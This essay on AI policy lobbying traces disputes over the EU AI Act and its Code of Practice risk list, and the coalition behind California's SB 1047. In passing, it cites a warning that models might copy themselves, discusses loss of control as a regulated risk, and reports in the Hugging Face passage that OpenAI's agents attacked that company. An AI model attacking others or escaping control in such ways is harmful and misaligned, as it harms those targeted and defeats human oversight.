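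The retailer doesn't have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights. Article 27 requires such an assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Avaaz and its partners had wanted it to cover all private high-risk uses. Digital-rights groups failed to remove the exemption for national security.

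Industry got only part of what it wanted. Microsoft got rid of mandatory independent experts, but neither it nor Google managed to limit the law to the most capable models. In Brussels Signal (2023), the Computer & Communications Industry Association complains that the deal "imposes stringent obligations on developers of cutting-edge technologies".

### Did the letters change the law?

The available evidence doesn't show that any of the letters changed a clause. According to the October 2022 letter, the Parliament and the Council had both already proposed rules for general-purpose AI. The Council adopted its position six weeks after the letter, but left the details to the Commission and included the disclaimer. If the letter influenced the Council, its position still didn't meet the letter's main demand.

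The timing of the 2023 brief is more suggestive of influence, since the Parliament voted for duties on foundation models two months after its publication. But the popularity of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the Parliament's interest. In March, a month before the brief came out, the two members leading the Parliament's work had already proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The Parliament later replaced that proposal with a milder one, although Amba Kak of AI Now had called for general-purpose models to count as high-risk.

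Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the Parliament's retreat to company lobbying. Its evidence is mostly that the retreat followed the busiest month of meetings. Right-wing members such as Axel Voss already thought the original proposal would make many harmless activities high-risk, and they may have needed little persuasion.

The Avaaz letter called for binding rules, and the EU agreed on them two weeks later, but the outcome doesn't show how much the letter contributed. The Parliament had insisted on binding rules since June, and the Commission had suggested a compromise by 30 November, according to the German AI Association (2023). Amnesty International, small businesses and many AI experts were also pressing the three governments.

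The extinction warnings of 2023 may have had a less direct effect. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, mentions the open letters from the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety in arguing for regulation. The warnings were clearly part of the debate about the Act, and they may have made a special tier for the most capable models easier to defend. A researcher would need accounts from the negotiators, or drafts that changed after officials discussed the letters, to show that the warnings caused the tier to be created.

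## The dispute over which risks the EU Code of Practice makes mandatory

The AI Act leaves much of the detail of its upper-tier duties to the Code of Practice, whose drafters had to decide which systemic risks every signatory must assess. They put large-scale discrimination on the mandatory list in November 2024 and removed it in March 2025.

Four risks stayed on the list: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Safety advocates have campaigned on all but manipulation for years. Organisations that work on catastrophic risk still joined the protest against the change, even though it could look like a victory for safety advocates over the ethics camp.

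### Who wrote the Code and who could influence it

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, chose independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright for all GPAI models. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance for models with systemic risk. These experts wrote the drafts, and everyone else could only comment. The AI Office gave the experts legal advice and required them to have no financial interest in the outcome.

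Nine people led the three groups on systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria, chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio chaired the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist at Stanford, chaired the one on governance. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes the backgrounds of three of the others. Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, Alexander Zacherl was an early member of it, and Markus Anderljung came from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The safety camp was therefore well represented among the nine, who included nobody from DAIR or the AI Now Institute.

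Outsiders had several ways to comment. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders could take part in the plenary, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The AI Office received 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The deadlines were short. The Commission published the second draft on 19 December 2024 and asked for comments by 15 January, a deadline that must have been hard to meet for a small organisation without full-time staff in Brussels.

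The chairs, who decided the code's text, held workshops for model providers, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists no equivalent for civil society. Consulting providers separately made sense because they know which tests are practical, but the workshops also gave them more time with the chairs.

### Why the list matters more than the Act's definition

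Summaries of the Code often repeat the Act's broad definition of systemic risk. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, for example, describes systemic risks as including "risks to fundamental rights and safety". The Code covers both kinds of risk but handles them differently.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to write scenarios of how each systemic risk they identify could lead to harm, collect relevant information, test the model, estimate the risk and keep monitoring it after release. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable and add safeguards if it is not. Testers need expertise, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work, and the Code treats 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for most tests. Independent outside evaluators must usually test the model too.

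Because CBRN weapons are on the mandatory list, a company has to do all this for them, spending weeks of expert time, whether or not it thinks its model is dangerous. Discrimination isn't on the list, so the company can stop after the identification stage if it concludes that discrimination by the same model isn't a systemic risk.

The Code is voluntary, and signing it does not prove that a company complies with the Act, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) treats the Code as the default way to show compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety and security chapter may also shape what governments elsewhere expect of frontier developers.

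### How the lists changed

The table shows how each version treated the disputed risks. "Mandatory" means every signatory must treat the risk as systemic. "Must consider" means a signatory has to consider the risk but may conclude it isn't systemic.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
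| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Must consider |
| Privacy | Optional | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |

The first draft had six mandatory risks: discrimination, the four that stayed mandatory, and the use of AI to automate AI research, which later versions treated as part of loss of control. The chairs had not decided how to treat AI-generated sexual images of children or non-consenting adults, and they asked for advice.

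The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept discrimination on the list but narrowed the category to illegal discrimination that resulted from a model's own tendencies, excluding lawful speech and deliberate misuse. One example was a model that passes a discriminatory pattern on to many products, much like the biased model behind the retailer's hiring tool. Signatories also had to consider privacy, surveillance and both kinds of sexual images when looking for further risks.

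In the third draft, the chairs moved all these risks to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration". Providers could choose whether to assess them. The chairs said they still considered some of the omitted risks serious, but that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, dealt with them better.

The final text requires signatories to treat the four risks as systemic. They must also list other risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and both kinds of sexual images, and then determine which of them the model poses. "Drawing on" is loose wording, so a company could spend very little time on an example it considers unimportant, but it can no longer skip the process altogether.

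The chairs made other changes that brought the text closer to the ethics camp's position. The final text lists concentration of power among the example risks, which no earlier version did. It also adds a model's capability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk. Harmful manipulation, one of the four mandatory risks, includes the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. An ethics advocate could use that clause to demand tests of whether a model manipulates some groups more easily than others, but not tests of whether it discriminates in screening job applications.

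### The civil-society letter

In spring 2025, sixteen organisations and individuals wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, as the letter is titled, objects to the "downgrading" of fundamental rights and of both kinds of sexual images. The word is accurate for discrimination, but the images had never been on the mandatory list. Developers previously had to consider the risk from them, and the third draft made this optional.

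The signatories pointed out that making risks optional would weaken several other parts of the Code. Outside evaluators would examine only the risks the provider had selected. A provider could also refuse to give its customers information about a risk it had left out. The retailer from the trilogue dispute would then have to test its hiring tool for religious bias without knowing whether the model's developer had looked for any.

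The letter answers three arguments for the third draft. The chairs had said they wanted to make compliance easy by adopting a framework many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks the chairs cited made a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. This is a strong reply, because a law that copies current practice keeps the gaps in it. The chairs' approach still had some value. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which signed the letter, had said in its response to the third draft that turning scattered company practices into a shared standard was worthwhile, although the safeguards were "considerably diluted" from the first draft.

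Another argument was that risks to rights arise mainly in finished products, so the companies that build those products should deal with those risks. The signatories answered that developers create many of the risks during training. For example, a company that builds an app on an image model can block suspected requests for sexual images of children, but only the model's developer can correct the training data.

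The last argument was about the legal definition of systemic risk. The letter supports its reading by citing negotiators of the Act, including the Parliament's rapporteur and representatives of the Spanish presidency of the Council. They had sent Virkkunen their own letter, published on 25 March.

### What safety organisations wanted

Most signatories of the civil-society letter belong to neither camp. They include the children's rights group 5Rights, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, the European Writers' Council, Avaaz and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. DAIR and the AI Now Institute did not sign.

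At least part of the safety side openly opposed removing discrimination from the mandatory risks, since The Future Society and Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, both did so and both work on the risks of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute isn't listed with them, but that is weak evidence that it disagreed with them, because it had campaigned in 2022 and 2023 for developers to have duties on discrimination.

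The signatories wanted more risks on the list and did not ask the chairs to remove any of the four that remained, which made the letter easy for a safety organisation to sign. Signing would have been much harder if the chairs had allowed only four risks and the signatories had wanted discrimination to replace loss of control.

Safety advocates welcomed the final text. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the Code will push leading companies towards safer practices. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) uses the Code as a standard for comparing the risk frameworks of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The indicator includes both the open search for risks and the four mandatory risks. This suggests that the institute was content with the combination, but the indicator appeared months after the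 drafting and doesn't show what the institute had asked for.

The clearest request to shorten the mandatory list came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models anyone can download. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) asks the chairs to move CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control to the optional appendix, leaving only cyber offence mandatory. Hugging Face argued that there was no accepted method for measuring those three risks, and that a large company could still produce some kind of report on them but small open developers, who depend on shared scientific methods, could not.

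Hugging Face also wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns, and it distrusted the research on loss of control because much of it came from companies that benefit when their models seem powerful. Both points resemble the ethics camp's criticism of extinction warnings. Hugging Face's objection about measurement was reasonable, but its judgement that loss of control was "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard looks worse since OpenAI's agents attacked the company sixteen months later.

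### Does a biased model pose a systemic risk?

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or the risk's negative effects, including those on fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale from the developer to the companies and people who use the model.

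In the third draft, the chairs emphasised the words "specific to". The civil-society letter emphasised that the definition names fundamental rights. The chairs' reading fits the grammar up to a point, because fundamental rights appear only in the condition about impact. A risk could seriously harm people's rights and still not be specific to advanced capabilities.

The letter makes a good point about context, though. Article 51 lets the Commission place a model in the upper tier because its impact matches that of the most capable models, even if its capabilities do not. If systemic risks always required the most advanced capabilities, the developer of such a model would have to assess risks that, by definition, the model could not pose.

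Suppose that 500 employers screen job applications with one of the most advanced models, and it wrongly rejects one in five qualified Muslim applicants. The impact on fundamental rights is obvious, and the bias spreads to every employer that uses the model. The shared model also makes the harm worse for each applicant. If five employers used unrelated tools with the same error rate, the chance that all five would wrongly reject a given qualified Muslim applicant would be about 1 in 3,000. If they all use one model that makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 1 in 5.

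The condition about capabilities is harder for discrimination to meet, because much weaker models can learn the same prejudice from their training text. The joint letter of October 2022 complained of anti-Muslim bias before ChatGPT existed. If "specific to" means that no weaker model poses the risk, discrimination doesn't qualify.

But that meaning would be too strict for the mandatory list as well. A specialised drug-design tool has already generated candidate chemical weapons, and older language models could already write propaganda. The chairs use a looser test in their own descriptions of CBRN and cyber risks. They consider whether advanced capabilities make an existing risk much worse, either by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or by increasing the damage they could do.

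Some discrimination meets this looser test. A more capable model can infer an applicant's religion from subtler clues, and employers may trust it enough to let it reject people without human review. A regulator could check by hiding the names on a set of applications and giving them to both an older model and an advanced one. If hiding the names removes the bias in the older model but not in the advanced one, the advanced model's capabilities are part of the cause. If both models are equally biased, the developer has a better argument that the risk isn't systemic, although the bias may still be illegal.

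Whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk therefore depends on the model, since the phrase "specific to" doesn't exclude it and the mention of fundamental rights doesn't automatically include it. The final text requires the developer to examine the model, which makes it a better interpretation of the Act than the third draft. The Commission's examples of systemic risk also include harmful discrimination, so a developer could hardly argue that the Act leaves the subject out.

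Exempting the four mandatory risks from the same examination is harder to justify. Irreversibility is one possible reason, because a company that wrongly dismisses the risk of a biological weapon may not get a chance to correct its mistake. But the Code treats irreversibility as a contributing characteristic of systemic risk rather than an essential one. Samwald and colleagues also say they took international approaches into account, which may explain the choice but doesn't show that discrimination at scale deserves less attention.

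### Why discrimination came off the list

There is little evidence of a clash between the two camps. No safety organisation is known to have asked the chairs to drop discrimination from the list, and two organisations that work on advanced AI signed the letter against dropping it. Bengio and the other chairs had themselves put discrimination on the list in the first two drafts. Their backgrounds may have made them more determined to keep loss of control than discrimination when they shortened the list, but this is a guess.

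Pressure from companies is a more plausible explanation. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the drafters' estimate that the rules on systemic risk would apply to only 5 to 15 companies at any time, so a few refusals to sign would have greatly weakened the Code. The civil-society letter expressed fear that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to reduce the Code's demands so that more companies would sign. The chairs' wish to build on existing company frameworks fits this explanation, as does the lobbying that followed. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, still criticized parts of the text as too complex and as going beyond the Act.

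But the chairs did not give companies everything they asked for. They rejected Hugging Face's request, and the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that the third draft made it harder for providers to avoid independent assessment. No document shows a company asking for discrimination in particular to be removed from the mandatory risks.

The best explanation is that the chairs made the choice themselves, partly to win the companies' support. The large developers already tested for most of the four remaining risks, so keeping those on the list added little work, while making discrimination mandatory would have required new work from nearly all of them. Safety advocates benefited because companies had already adopted many of their priorities, so the advocates didn't need to defeat the ethics camp to keep those priorities in the Code.

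The Commission may also have influenced the decision. In the second draft, the Commission's AI Office warned that the definition of systemic risk had to be the same for all providers, including those that never signed the Code, and suggested moving the list of risks to its guidelines. The Office was the chairs' legal adviser when they adopted the narrower reading.

The partial reversal in July followed the protests and addressed the signatories' complaint that the third draft had replaced an investigation of risks with an optional selection. The timing suggests the protests had some effect, but it doesn't show how much civil society contributed, because the legislators' objections were at least as hard for the Commission to ignore.

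### The position since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for GPAI models on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. No enforcement decision on discrimination as a systemic risk is publicly known yet.

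By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, while Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The AI Office can ask signatories how they searched for risks beyond the mandatory four, and can challenge a company that dismissed the risk of discrimination without testing for it. Meta has to find another way to show that it meets the Act's duties, which cover risks to fundamental rights.

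The chairs' argument that other laws deal better with discrimination has weakened. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools until at least December 2027, though it also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery from December 2026. Until the high-risk rules apply, systemic risk assessment is one of the few parts of the Act that could make a developer look for bias in a model that employers use. The AI Office can encourage changes to the Code when it reviews it. Hugging Face expected the next review about two years after the third draft, which would let both camps ask in 2027 for discrimination to return to the mandatory list.

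## Who backed SB 1047 and what each group gained

In Brussels, both camps commented on texts that officials, legislators and appointed experts had written. Advocates in California had more control because an outside organisation can help a legislator draft a bill and then campaign for it as its sponsor. SB 1047 had three sponsors with different aims, and it combined safety duties for developers of the largest models with whistleblower protections, a public computing cluster and rules on the price of computing power.

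Unions, Hollywood actors and the National Organization for Women came to support SB 1047, but the best-known AI ethics organisations did not. So in this campaign, safety advocates found allies mostly outside the AI safety and AI ethics camps.

### The three sponsors

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns on legislation for the non-profit that published the 2023 extinction statement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, quotes the fund's letter supporting the bill. The letter cites the extinction statement and a warning from METR that it was "no longer obvious" that the next models would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm.

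Economic Security California Action was more concerned with concentrated markets. Its letter said Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models. These companies also owned businesses that supplied the AI industry or bought from it, so they could offer some competitors better deals than others. The AI Now Institute describes the industry in much the same way.

Encode Justice, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 as a teenager in San Jose, had the strongest roots in AI ethics of the bill's sponsors. Its first campaign opposed Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments, often made by algorithms that critics considered biased against Black defendants. By 2024, Revanur was describing the group as a movement for "safe, equitable AI", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee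 on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). She told legislators in June that a handful of companies were shaping her generation's future without its consent. She did not mention biased algorithms, and neither did the passage from Encode Justice's letter that the Senate committee quoted. The group's history linked the campaign to the ethics camp, but the group did not add a demand about discrimination.

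The sponsors also used one another's arguments. Ari Kagan, who testified for Economic Security California Action, spoke mainly about pandemics and attacks on the electricity grid. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund praised the bill for "leveling the playing field for academics and startups". This may have been ordinary campaign discipline, but it suggests that none of the sponsors found the others' aims hard to defend.

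### What the bill combined

The testing, security and shutdown duties most directly served the first sponsor's aim, while the whistleblower clauses served all three sponsors' aims. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company's new model can plan an attack on a power grid, and her manager wants to release it anyway. The attorney general is unlikely to learn about the problem unless the engineer reports it, and she may keep quiet if the company can fire her for reporting it.

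Current and former OpenAI employees made a similar point in an open letter that June, listing the "further entrenchment of existing inequalities" and misinformation as risks alongside human extinction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) begins with an extract from the letter.

The pricing rules came closest to Economic Security California Action's main concern. The bill would have required cloud providers with large enough clusters to publish a uniform price schedule, and developers of covered models to do the same for access to their models. Without uniform prices, a cloud provider could charge $2 per chip-hour to a start-up it partly owns and $3 to that start-up's rival. If each needed 10 million chip-hours to train a model, the rival would pay $10 million more. Cloud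 providers could still have given discounts to public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers.

These rules were weaker than the phrase "ban on price discrimination" suggests. The schedule would have set a price for each quantity, so a provider could still have charged less per hour to customers who bought a lot of computing power, which start-ups usually can't do. The bill also prohibited only "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" in setting prices. Much of that was presumably already illegal, so the public price list was probably more useful than the prohibition.

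CalCompute, the bill's public computing cluster, addressed the same imbalance by increasing the supply of computing power. The Senate committee cited a Washington Post report that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, wanted start-ups, researchers and community groups to share the cluster. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, praised this part of it.

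CalCompute was easier for safety advocates to accept because its first purpose was to support research on how to deploy large models safely, though they might still worry that cheaper computing power would bring more competitors into the AI race. The $100 million cost threshold Wiener later added also meant that a university or start-up could do a lot of work on the cluster before the safety duties applied to it.

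The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but objected to a plan that would have let the state accept private donations for the CalCompute cluster. The institute warned that the money would probably come from the companies the bill regulated, which could "implicitly facilitate regulatory capture". For example, a university that relied on a Google-funded cluster might hesitate to publish research that embarrassed Google. The institute recommended limiting donors' influence and favoring public money. The June version of the bill still allowed private donations.

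### How the amendments changed the bill

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times, according to the dates in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The table compares the version the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April with the June version and the final text.

| Provision | April 2024 | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Developers could avoid most duties by ruling out dangerous capabilities in advance | All developers of covered models must assess the risk before use or release | Same duty |
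| Outside audits | As appropriate | A certificate required before release, from 2028 | An annual audit, from 2026 |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations to the attorney general | Author promises to expand protection | Also covers reports of dangerous models, reports to the Labor Commissioner and retaliation by contractors |
| CalCompute | A state department creates the cluster | Same | A consortium plans the cluster, if the legislature funds the work |
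| Pricing rules | Uniform public prices for computing power and model access | Same | Absent from the official summary |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The division works under a five-member board | A nine-member board approves rules, and developers report to the attorney general |

The amendments weakened some parts of the bill and strengthened others. In June, the Assembly committee removed the provision that let developers exempt themselves, which required them to judge a model before it existed. It also closed a loophole that would have let a developer avoid most duties by copying its own model to other machines and calling the copy a "derivative". Finally, it replaced the instruction to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model with a clear prohibition.

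The committee also made audits mandatory. The Future of Life Institute had asked for this in the spring, saying that large companies should not be "grading their own homework". It had unsuccessfully made nearly the same demand during the AI Act negotiations. The final bill would have required audits two years earlier than the June proposal, but it would no longer have required developers to get an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

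Other changes narrowed the bill. Before Wiener added the cost threshold, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations or expected to perform as well as such a model. A later amendment added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which protected most companies that adapt existing models. Amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have issued safety guidance and accredited auditors.

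CalCompute changed the most. In the April version, consultants from national laboratories, public universities, professional associations and business would have planned it, and a state department would have built it. In the final version, a broader consortium would have produced only a report with a framework for the cluster, and only if it received funding. The final version gave people ethics advocates wanted to include, such as labour representatives, a better chance of a seat, but it also made the project less certain.

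It is less clear whether the final bill kept the pricing rules. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the official summary of the final bill, which still requires cloud providers to check whether customers plan to train a covered model. The summary doesn't mention prices, but such summaries can leave out minor clauses, so this doesn't prove that legislators deleted the rules. If they did, Economic Security California Action lost its most distinctive demand and got only an unfunded plan for CalCompute.

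The safety duties and whistleblower protection therefore stayed more intact than the measures against concentration. SB 53, the narrower 2025 law, also kept whistleblower protection and CalCompute, but legislators dropped independent audits from it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*.

### Who supported the bill

The April analysis lists 41 supporters. Judging by their names and stated purposes, about 14 were AI safety organisations, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute. Another 21 or so were companies and investors, most of them small. The remaining six were a district council of the Iron Workers union; the progressive group Indivisible; the Foresight Institute, which promotes new technologies; ForHumanity, which writes criteria for auditing AI systems; and the bill's other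 two sponsors.

Apart from Encode Justice, ForHumanity was the closest on the list to an AI ethics organisation, because its criteria cover bias and privacy. The list included no traditional civil-rights organisations. All nine opponents were business associations.

By 18 June, the list had 39 supporters. The California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University had joined, and five earlier supporters were missing. At least three of the five still backed the bill. A representative of the Future of Life Institute spoke for it at that day's hearing, and the sponsors counted the Iron Workers and the AI company Imbue among its supporters in September.

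Two digital-rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, registered as "support if amended" in June. They were not members of the coalition, because they wanted changes to the bill before they would support it.

The opposition had grown to 19 organisations, and two more opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Many of the new opponents were general business groups. One was the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents companies that supply roadwork equipment and were unlikely to train a $100 million model.

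The final picture comes from the sponsors themselves. On the day of the veto, they published a summary of their coalition in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). It named:

- SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the United Food and Commercial Workers, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions;
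- the National Organization for Women, the Latino Community Foundation and Parents Together;
- more than 180 artists, 100 youth leaders and 70 academic researchers;
- more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies;
- start-ups that develop or use AI, including Imbue, Magic and Notion.

This press release gave a generous count of the coalition. It included 77% of California's voters and the state legislature, although 25 legislators had voted against the final bill. The figure for employees was probably generous too, because the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* describes the 113 or more signatories of their letter as current and former employees.

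Still, the coalition had clearly changed since April, when the list contained one union and many small companies. It had also gained two groups that work on equality, the National Organization for Women and, more loosely, the Latino Community Foundation. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against harmful practices at large technology companies, ran a petition that gathered more than 7,000 signatures. None of the three lists includes DAIR, AI Now or any other organisation known mainly for research on AI ethics. The September list was only a summary, so a small ethics group could be missing from it, but the sponsors are unlikely to have left out a famous one.

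The Assembly committee nevertheless used the ethics camp's ideas to make its case. Its analysis quotes the AI principles of TechEquity, an organisation that wants technology to benefit everyone equitably. These principles place the burden of proof on those who develop, sell and use AI tools, and call for action against concentrated power. TechEquity was not on either committee's list of supporters.

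Advocates worried about discrimination also had another bill to work on. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that strengthened SB 1047, wrote AB 2930, which would have required companies to assess automated tools that make important decisions about people and to tell people when they used one. The Assembly passed it 50 to 14 on 21 May, the day SB 1047 first passed the Senate, according to CalChamber (2024). The Senate moved AB 2930 to the inactive file on 31 August, and it died there.

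An organisation with two lobbyists and an interest in biased hiring software had good reason to assign them to AB 2930. Its absence from the SB 1047 campaign would be weak evidence of its views on catastrophic risk. Business groups opposed both bills, so the timing doesn't show that either bill harmed the other.

### Why unions, artists and women's groups joined

The groups' own letters don't fit very well with the simplest explanation for the broad coalition, which is that each group supported safety rules in return for something its members needed.

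In September, SAG-AFTRA asked its 160,000 members to support the bill. More than 180 artists, many of them union members, also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. They thanked him for signing two bills on digital replicas, the AI-generated copies that studios could use in place of performers. They wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". The performers had already won the protection they needed most, and they had no obvious professional stake in a law on biological weapons or attacks on power grids.

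The National Organization for Women supported SB 1047 for a reason similar to those safety advocates gave. *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) reports that the group was responding to experts' claims about "how dangerous this incredible technology can be" without responsible development. Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women in California, warned that it would be too late to impose guardrails once a company had built the first "independent thinking AI".

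Both women's groups also discussed how AI could disproportionately harm vulnerable people. This argument connected the two camps' concerns better than most of the campaign's material did. If a cyberattack shuts down the electricity grid for a week, a wealthy household can go to a hotel, while someone who relies on a home ventilator may die. An organisation that works for equality therefore has a reason to care about catastrophes, even if it has no view on human extinction.

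The unions could still expect some practical benefits. The final bill included protection from retaliation, a familiar union demand, and gave labour organisations a possible role in planning CalCompute. But these were modest gains for unions whose members mostly work in hospitals, shops and public services. A general distrust of large technology companies may have mattered more. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the veto on the industry's "deep pocketed" influence, an argument familiar to union organisers.

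### Which companies supported it

The largest developers had already promised to do much of what the bill required. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI told the White House that they would let independent experts test their models before release. According to Kagan, Google, Meta and OpenAI made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

Both sides used these promises as evidence. Supporters said that the bill would only make companies keep their word, and Wiener told the Assembly committee that a future chief executive under pressure to make profits might not keep it voluntarily. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), the business coalition argued that state law would fragment a national approach that included the same White House commitments. Wiener had the better argument on enforcement, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise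 faces no penalty. But the bill could still have burdened companies, since a voluntary promise leaves them free to decide how much testing is enough.

Few large developers supported the bill publicly. Anthropic said it was good on balance, according to the sponsors. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, praised it, which was consistent with his having signed the pause letter.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a four-page letter, arguing that AI rules should come from the federal government and that SB 1047 would threaten competitiveness. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a commentary by a supporter of the bill, criticizes the letter for not identifying any specific provision that would cause harm. OpenAI had no need to cite provisions if it objected mainly to state regulation, but the omission makes it hard to tell whether the company would have accepted the same duties in a federal law.

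The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI development, called the bill's requirements technically infeasible. Its statement appears in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

Start-ups were divided. Many of the small companies on the April list probably expected to stay far below the thresholds, and cheaper computing power would have helped them. But the National Federation of Independent Business opposed the bill, and so did the head of a small weather-forecasting company from San Diego who testified in June. He admitted that the bill wouldn't cover his model, but he feared that rules for large developers would reduce investment. He also feared that a company like his could fail if someone misused the larger model it was built on and the developer had to shut that model down.

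The campaign also described the bill differently to different audiences. Senator Scott Wiener's office called it a "light touch" measure that turned existing commitments into law. Geoffrey Hinton supported it because he wanted "legislation with real teeth". Both descriptions had some basis, since the bill covered very few companies but could have stopped one of them from releasing a model. Wiener's description was useful with legislators who feared for California's technology industry, while Hinton's was useful with people who distrusted it.

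### The votes

SB 1047 passed its early votes easily. Three committees passed it with no votes against, and the Senate approved it 32 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly's privacy committee approved it 8 to 0 in June, but Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that all three Republicans on the committee declined to vote.

Resistance grew over the summer. The bill passed the Assembly's judiciary committee by 9 votes to 1 and its appropriations committee by 11 to 3. The full Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9. The Senate vote in May had been 32 to 1, so most of the new opponents must have been senators who had not voted then.

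These majorities were comfortable for passing a law, but overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. The Senate's 30 votes exceeded that threshold by three, while the Assembly's 48 fell six short.

### The polls

The sponsors' claim that 77% of California voters supported the bill is hard to assess, because their release doesn't identify the poll or quote the question. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation, ran three polls of Californians on the bill. Its position doesn't make the results wrong, but few respondents could have known much about SB 1047, so many would have had to rely on the pollster's description.

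Pollsters could ask whether companies should test powerful AI models for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, or whether California should create a new board to regulate AI developers and fine them up to 30% of their computing costs. Both questions would describe real parts of SB 1047, but the first would probably get far more support. A fair question would have to mention the duties, the penalties and the high cost threshold together. Even then, respondents who said yes might not care enough to contact the governor. The sponsors reported that more than 4,000 people called Newsom's office in September, which is better evidence of strong support, though only from a small and highly motivated group.

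## Why some critics of industry withheld support from SB 1047

The best-known AI ethics organisations were not on the lists of SB 1047's supporters, but the lists don't show why. Several other groups that distrust large technology companies publicly explained their positions. Some wanted a very different bill or feared this one would strengthen the largest firms, and one thought industry lobbyists had already ruined it.

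### Where rights groups and researchers stood

Accountable Tech ran the petition for SB 1047. Its *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024) called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" and described Americans as "unconsenting guinea pigs". Gebru and her co-authors had made a similar complaint about consent in 2023, so someone who shared the ethics camp's worries about corporate power could still support the bill.

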